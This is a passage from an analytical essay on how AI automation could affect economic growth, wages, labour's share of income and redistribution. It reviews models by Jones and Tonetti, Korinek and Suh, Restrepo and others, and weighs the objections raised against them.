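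The 87% estimate is sensitive to its inputs. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5. A share above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without further automation. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the result disappears. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. That version attributed essentially all TFP growth to automation. A month later, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave, put automation's contribution to economic growth at around half. It seems safe to conclude that new automation mattered a great deal, but not that its contribution is known to within a few percentage points.

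### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate the future. In the simulation, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. This raises output, some of which pays for more research.

In one scenario, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the pace they have in American private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed at 2%. The results are almost the same for the first 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks always need people.

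The other scenario assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines eventually do every essential task, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so this means growth keeps accelerating until something the model leaves out, such as an energy shortage, slows it down. If a few essential tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

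These figures have changed too. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones showed growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the faster scenario, which he now called "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. His figures for the slower scenario had hardly changed.

### Automating research as well as production

Automating production alone can make growth much faster without making the growth rate keep rising. Today each extra machine adds less than the one before, because the number of people who can work alongside it is limited. If machines could do every task, twice as many machines would produce twice as much. Suppose that $100 worth of machines then produces $40 of output a year, their owners reinvest 20% of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The owners add $8 of machines and lose $5, so the economy grows by 3% a year indefinitely. If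 an invention doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 11% (16% − 5%) and stays there.

Growth can keep accelerating only if the machines keep getting better, so it matters whether they also do the research. Trammell and Korinek (2023) survey models of automated production and automated research in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. They find that automating production can sharply raise growth by itself, while automating research speeds it up further but may not be enough alone. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in 2019 that growth could explode if AI fully automated both. Benjamin Jones argues in *AI in Research & Development* that AI's effect on research may become its most important economic effect, because it could change the growth rate itself.

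Research productivity falls as ideas get harder to find, which is an obstacle to explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's model, once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Research costs money, so growth explodes only if doubling the stock of ideas eventually multiplies output by more than eight. In the slower scenario, doubling it multiplies output by about seven. Population growth makes up the difference, so the growth rate still rises slowly, towards 19% a year in the very distant future. In the faster scenario, doubling the stock of ideas multiplies output by about 70, far more than explosive growth requires.

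The sevenfold increase is close enough to the eightfold threshold that small corrections matter. With an elasticity of 0.3, the paper's formula gives capital a long-run share of income of 41%, but the text gives 36%. Using 41% raises the increase to more than tenfold, so growth would eventually explode in the slower scenario as well.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add another source of acceleration. In their model, progress in one field of research helps the others (better software might help engineers design chips, for example), and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In their simulation of an economy where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years.

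Korinek and colleagues get a much smaller effect from research. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Research budgets rise in line with GDP, by about a third, which lifts the growth of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, but this makes little difference over a few years. Korinek is an author of both papers, so the results differ more because of what each model includes than because of a difference of opinion. The scenarios leave out the loop in which AI research improves AI, and Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is likely a lower bound.

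Estimates of how strong this loop would be rest mostly on judgment. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would keep AI progress accelerating. It gives 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These odds are for AI progress, which could accelerate for years before it had a comparable effect on GDP.

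Standard models also assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this because research can be divided only so far into tasks that researchers can do at the same time. A million automated chemists could test a million compounds at once, but most of the chemists would have to wait if each experiment depended on the result of the last. Epoch AI still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually.

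### Whether the scenarios assume slow automation

Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak in 2026, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's faster scenario. The blogger argues that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer learning from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. Bayesian Investor also expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. If human labour is no longer a weak link after that, σ matters much less.

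Jones and Tonetti's equations can show how much depends on the speed of automation. As long as capital's share of income is steady, growth in their model is roughly

growth = improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table uses their values of 0.5% for the improvement of people and 0.3 for σ.

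| Automation rate | Time until machines take over half of today's human tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.9% |
| 4% (computer industry) | 17 years | 6.2% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29% |

Growth in the simulations starts somewhat lower than this, partly because they include a drag on productivity that fades over time.

Bayesian Investor is right that the assumed speed of automation largely determines the result. Even the faster scenario begins with machines taking over 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth of 30% would require machines to take over about a fifth of them each year, roughly twelve times the rate of automation in private business since 1950.

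The earlier estimate from test scores, which used partly invented weights, was that machines could now do between 3% and 23% of paid work. If the high figure is right and firms automate all 23% within ten years, the automation rate is about 2.6% a year and the economy grows by about 4% a year. If firms take only two years, the automation rate is 13% and growth is about 19%. That growth can last only if machines learn to do more work in the meantime, and firms would have to reorganise far faster than they ever have. Jones gives driverless cars as an example of slow adoption. They still do only a small part of the world's driving more than twenty years after they first raced across a desert.

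Coey (2026) raises a different objection in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines at every task in proportion, but real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding up production, because that is where the money would be. In the contract economy, once drafting is cheap, inventors have more reason to work on negotiation than on making drafts even cheaper. This is probably the best criticism of the slower scenario, since it follows from the weak links themselves. But it assumes that research can fix the bottleneck, which may not be true if clients simply want to negotiate with a person.

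Coey also suggests that AI could make scientists better at finding and combining earlier work. New ideas would then not become harder to find as quickly, and the model would understate future growth because its estimates come from decades of research by people. Coey proposes adding "digital workers" to the model as well. A program that does a person's task already counts as capital, so this addition matters only if companies can multiply such programs faster than other machines. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

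### Energy, materials and slow experiments

Even if machines did every human task, the economy would still need things that intelligence can't produce by itself. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of the main limits after 2030. Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and political systems may be slow to change.

The weak-link formula can be used to estimate how far a fixed energy supply would limit output. Suppose that energy receives 6% of income and everything else becomes free, so *s* is 94%. Output would then rise to 3.3 times today's level if σ is 0.3 and about 17 times if σ is 0.5. At 30% growth a year, the economy would reach the lower limit in under five years and the higher one in about eleven.

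A rich economy full of robots could build many power stations, so the energy supply would not stay fixed. But ten years of 30% growth would make output almost 14 times as large. If energy use per dollar of output fell by 2% a year, the world would need about 11 times as much energy as it uses now. Solar power has been doubling roughly every three years, which is nearly fast enough, but it still supplies only a small part of the world's energy. Building it at that pace would also take huge amounts of copper and other metals, and a new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Robots could dig faster, but mining companies would still have to get permits and persuade the people who live nearby.

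Experiments can be hard to speed up for similar reasons. Suppose a medicine takes ten years to develop, including seven years of trials. If AI did everything else instantly, the medicine would still take seven years. Companies could test many more medicines at once, so patients might eventually have far more to choose from, but if an AI needed the results of one trial to design the next, the next would take another seven years. Good simulations could replace some trials if regulators came to trust them, but that would take years of comparing simulations with real patients.

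Slow experiments would delay new inventions more than the use of existing ones. Companies can build another million copies of a working robot without new research. Output could therefore grow very quickly for several years while companies copied existing machines, then slow down when further growth depended on discoveries that took longer to test.

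## Working out what happens to wages and who receives the income

Most workers could become poorer even in an economy that grows by 30% a year. Automation's displacement effect pushes wages down, because people who lose their tasks compete for the remaining work. Its productivity effect pushes wages up by making that work more valuable. If drafts in the contract economy were free and unlimited, firms would want many more negotiators and might pay them far more than $50,000 a year, unless the eighty former drafters could all negotiate too.

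### Which part of a job the machine takes

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two American jobs that computers changed over about forty years. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, and left them the difficult cases where accounts don't match. Their pay rose 39% and their employment fell 32%. For inventory clerks, software and scanners took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, and left mainly counting and stocking. Their pay fell 13%, but their employment rose 175%.

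The total wage bill moved in the opposite direction from pay. It fell by about 5% for the accounting clerks (1.39 × 0.68 = 0.95) and more than doubled for the inventory clerks (0.87 × 2.75 = 2.39).

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to how many people can do the remaining tasks. When a machine takes over a job's easier tasks, fewer people qualify for the rest, and those who do can charge more. If it takes over the expert tasks instead, almost anyone can do the job. They tested this on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, measuring expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in each task's description. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%.

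The same machine can raise some workers' pay and lower others' within one profession. A coding tool does the less expert part of a senior programmer's work but the more expert part of a junior's, so Autor and Thompson expect seniors' pay to rise and juniors' pay to fall, possibly with more people entering the field. So far, however, American employers have been hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. In medicine, AI that diagnoses well could lower doctors' pay and raise the pay of nurses who take on diagnosis, if the law allows them to.

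### When machines take over most tasks

These effects depend on machines leaving part of each job to people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study what happens as that part shrinks. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers is near the bottom, and walking over rough ground is much higher. As compute grows, machines can do every task up to a higher point in the ranking.

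The tasks in this model are tiny, such as recalling a fact or reading an expression on someone's face. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only combine these tasks in new ways. Writing instructions for chatbots was a new job, but it combined deciding what one wants, writing, reading and judging, which people already did. In the model, a new job therefore protects people only if it includes tasks that machines cannot yet do.

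Their formulas give the following results for an illustrative economy with ten machines for every worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. A machine and a worker are equally productive at any task the machine can do.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
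| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise until machines can do about 70% of tasks, because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, which limit total output. Wages then fall as too many people crowd into too few tasks. Once machines can do about 91% of tasks, some people have to do the same work as machines, and everyone earns what a machine earns. Steadily rising wages are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

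Building more machines helps workers, as long as some tasks still need people. At 80% automation, the wage is 3.7 with ten machines per worker and 7.7 with twenty. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In their simulations, the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year. Wage growth is fastest, at 18%, when machines take over 9% of those tasks each year. If they take over 15% a year, wage growth falls to 6%, and if they take over more than 18% a year, wages end up at the level of a machine's earnings.

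In the 15% case, wages grow forever while the labour share goes to zero, because output grows three times as fast as wages. (Korinek and Suh's text gives a labour share of one here, but their own wage formula implies zero.)

### Whether the hard tasks ever run out

Machines can keep taking over a small part of the remaining work forever only if there is no hardest task. Korinek and Suh call this an unbounded distribution of complexity. If the distribution has a thick tail, so that a lot of work is extremely complex, each increase in compute lets machines do only a little more of the remaining work, and wages can keep rising. If the tail is thin, machines take over the remaining work faster than the economy can build more machines, and wages eventually collapse.

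Wages also collapse if task complexity has an upper limit. In a simulation where machines can do every task after 20 years, wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before year 20. If machines reach that point in only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, where rapid automation is followed by a long tail of hard tasks, wages also collapse but start to recover around year nine, when there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

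An upper limit on what people can do seems more plausible, because a human brain has finite computing power. Any work that permanently stays with people would probably do so because of law or custom, such as a rule that only people may be judges. Governments could also slow automation deliberately. Korinek and Suh find that this could keep wages growing in the 20-year scenario, but would eventually prevent nearly all the output that full automation would have made possible.

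### A wage set by the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the bounded case and assumes that AGI can do all work, given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or advancing science, which must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. Supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and academic economics.

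The supply of bottleneck work has to keep growing, and the number of people doesn't grow nearly as fast as compute. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people, because compute is worth more when used for other work.

In the simplest version, where all work is bottleneck work, the result is

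output = value of a unit of compute × (total compute + compute needed to replace all workers)

wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

The worker in the second formula does whichever of their tasks would take a machine the most compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. If replacing a person takes as much computation as the lower estimate, the work needs ten chips and the wage is $20 an hour. At the higher estimate, it needs a thousand chips and the wage is $2,000 an hour. But a machine may need far less computation than a brain. If half a chip is enough for the worker's most compute-intensive task, the wage is $1 an hour.

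People doing supplementary work earn less than this formula gives. If they earned more, it would be worth using compute to replace them.

Before AGI, more compute makes workers more valuable, because they do what computers can't. In Restrepo's model, this stops once machines do all the bottleneck work. Output then grows as fast as compute, while each worker adds the same amount as before. If compute produces 90% of output and workers 10%, doubling compute raises output by 90% and lowers the labour share to about 5%.

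Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second. Replacing 3.5 billion workers, at 10^16 operations a second each, would take 3.5 × 10^25. If AGI existed and compute doubled every year from today's level, the labour share could be at most half after about 15 years and 1% after about 22. Using the higher estimate for the brain would make both dates less than seven years later.

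Wages can still grow if machines also do research, because inventions make every unit of compute, and therefore every worker, more productive. If compute grows by 20% a year and ideas get harder to find as fast as Jones and Tonetti assume, Restrepo's formulas imply that wages eventually grow by about 7% a year and output by about 27%, so labour's share of income still falls towards zero.

### How much the wage floor protects

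Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the rest of the economy has to pay them at least that much.

This guarantee is limited because the earlier economy in the proof has no compute. In the table from Korinek and Suh's model, full automation returns the wage to 1.0, which is what people earned without machines but 79% below the peak. People today already earn more because of computers, so the proof doesn't guarantee that they will keep their current wages. It also applies only to the total, so some workers could lose a great deal while others gained.

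The proof also assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If land and energy were scarce too, the workers in the zone would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of both, and that the total of wages and rents would still not fall. But a worker who pays rent could still be worse off. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals whose owners receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their slowest scenario.

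Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that before the Industrial Revolution land was scarce and most people earned barely enough to survive. Output in rich countries has since grown about 20-fold, and wages grew with it because labour became the scarce input. AGI would end that scarcity, and wages could even fall below what a person needs to live on, since machines don't need food.

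How painful the change is depends partly on what limits automation. If AGI arrives while compute is still expensive, Restrepo expects machines to take over work gradually and total wages to rise as they do. If compute is plentiful and companies are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's wages, while those whose work is still hard to automate earn large premiums.

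### Why comparative advantage doesn't save the labour share

Economists often answer fears about machines with the principle of comparative advantage, which is that even someone who is worse at everything should do the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft ten contracts or negotiate two, while a person can draft one or negotiate one. The machine gives up five drafts for each contract it negotiates, while the person gives up only one, so people should negotiate and machines should draft.

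This works while machines are scarce. Ten people can negotiate ten contracts an hour, which is enough to keep one machine busy drafting. But if the firms have a hundred machines, most of the machines would have nothing to draft, so machines negotiate too. An hour of a person's negotiating then saves half an hour of machine time, so if a machine rents for $10 an hour, the person earns $5. Another thousand machines would produce many more contracts without raising that wage.

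The original theory, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade, has the same feature. When one country is much larger than the other, the larger country makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. People can use comparative advantage to decide which work to do, but it doesn't ensure that their wages keep up with output or even cover their food.

### Physical work and the human touch

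*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) objects that machines may never do some essential physical tasks. If physical and mental work each account for half of output and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, the labour share settles at 50% instead of falling to zero. With an elasticity below one, as most of the growth models assume, the labour share would rise towards 100%, because people would be doing the only scarce work.

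All of this depends on the task being impossible for machines. Restrepo lets some tasks need vastly more compute than others, and compute eventually grows enough for machines to do them all. In Bara's numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as mental work, and machines still take it over after about 92 years. (The dates mean little, because the example has only half a million workers and treats the world's computing capacity per second as if it were per year.) Humans do these tasks with limited energy and finite brains, so it is hard to see why no machine ever could. A long delay is much more likely, and 30 or 40 years of scarcity would last a plumber's whole career.

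Some work may also stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Computers have beaten the best chess players since 1997, but audiences still want to watch people play. Some people think only a person should sentence someone to prison, even if a machine would be fairer. Restrepo expects most such preferences to give way if the machine is good enough, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. The argument is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less so for sport or religious services.

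These preferences wouldn't have to be common to support a lot of wage income. Labour now receives about 60% of American income. If the economy became ten times as large and people spent 6% of their income on work they wanted a human to do, total wages would be the same as today. But the labour share would be 6%, and workers would depend on the tastes of whoever owned the machines.

### Living on capital and transfers

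Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, accept that full automation will probably make wages collapse, but they still want it as soon as possible. In *Life after work* (2025), they argue that people will live on investments, rents and government payments instead. They compare this to the end of child labour, when richer families no longer needed their children's wages. They also mention Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can get pensions of over $5,700 a month.

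Their most specific claim is that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. This is possible, since paying about 265 million adults that much would cost $40 trillion, or 14% of an economy ten times today's size. But it would take around four fifths of federal revenue, even after the tenfold growth, and that revenue now comes mostly from taxes on wages. Drago reports in *The Intelligence Curse* that taxes on companies provided only 6.5% of American government revenue in 2022. To keep its revenue growing with output, the government would have to tax the owners of machines much more heavily than it does now.

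Barnett and colleagues also expect even small investments to provide a comfortable life, but that depends on the size of the investment. If $10,000 of shares rose tenfold and then paid 5% a year, the owner would receive $5,000 a year. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, estimates that 40% of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*). Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing might starve, but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies. They note that social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to 15–35%.

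Autor and Thompson prefer universal basic capital, which would give everyone a substantial share of productive assets from birth. A basic income needs political support every year, while property is harder to take away once people own it. If governments gave these assets only to newborns and young people, it would take decades for most adults to have them, so Autor and Thompson recommend starting now. They also recommend wage insurance for people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. An American programme for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to about two years. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner and earned around $18,000 more over four years, not counting the payments.

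Neither policy would help most of the world's workers, many of whom live in countries that own few data centres and would have little to tax.

### Whether those in power would share the income

Drago doubts that governments would keep sharing wealth with people they no longer need. States build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, and companies pay well because they have to compete for staff. If their income came from AI instead of workers, both would lose these reasons to invest in people. He calls this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that export oil or minerals while most of their people stay poor.

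Oil states have a mixed record. Drago compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar incentives, so something else must explain why Oman's ruler spent so much more on public services.

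Qatar is an oil state too, but most of its workers are migrants who can't claim the generous benefits that citizens receive. Barnett and colleagues assume that people would be in the position of Qatar's citizens, with machines as the migrants. Drago fears that most people would get none of the money once they were no longer needed as workers.

The main reason to expect a better outcome in democracies is that people can vote for redistribution. Barnett and colleagues argue that if the rich could stop redistribution, they would have abolished progressive taxes long ago. But those taxes developed while the rich still needed workers, and workers could strike. Autor and Thompson point out that American politicians already treat adults without jobs as less deserving, and worry that a democracy might not last if nearly everyone in it claimed public support.

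*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a longer series that replaced Drago's essay, proposes making AI safer, spreading control of it widely and strengthening democratic institutions. It argues that institutional solutions alone wouldn't be stable, because the incentives would keep working against them, so it also calls for technology that keeps people economically useful. Such tools would probably help for a while. But if Restrepo is right about the long run, no tool can keep the labour share from falling once machines can do all the bottleneck work, and people would have to rely on ownership and votes.

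### Whether lost wages would shrink the market for AI

Workers are also customers, so automation could reduce the demand that makes it profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which every firm foresees this. In their illustration, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, so a firm saves $70 on a $100 wage. The displaced worker replaces only $30 of the lost wage, which leaves their income $70 lower. Workers spend half their pay on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales.

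If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the rest. It therefore automates any task that costs less than $66.50 to integrate into its operations. The ten firms together would make the most profit if they automated only the tasks that cost less than $35. A firm that holds back alone gives up its savings and still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs, so firms automate even when they foresee the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would correct this. In the example, the tax would be $31.50 per task. A basic income would support people without jobs, but it wouldn't change what each firm gains by automating.

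The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem gets smaller but doesn't disappear when owners spend some of their profits this way. Across the whole economy, however, the $70 the firm saves is still income for its owners, who can spend it elsewhere or invest it.

The danger is that owners neither spend nor invest enough of their income for the economy to sell everything it produces. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which workers receive $60 and spend 90%, while owners receive $40 and spend half. Consumption is then $74, so investment has to be $26 for everything to be sold. If wages fall to $20 and owners receive $80, consumption drops to $58 and investment has to rise to $42. An economy rushing to build data centres, power stations and robots could easily invest that much. If investors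 lost confidence, sales would fall and the economy would go into recession despite the technological boom.

The effect on AI companies would vary by customer. A supermarket chain whose customers had lost their jobs would have less to spend on AI, while a company that builds power stations for data centres might want more. Drago suggests that production would increasingly serve the goals of states and very rich owners, such as defending territory or settling Mars. AI companies could earn a great deal from such customers, but most of their present revenue depends, directly or indirectly, on people who earn wages, and that revenue could fall before the new customers replaced it.
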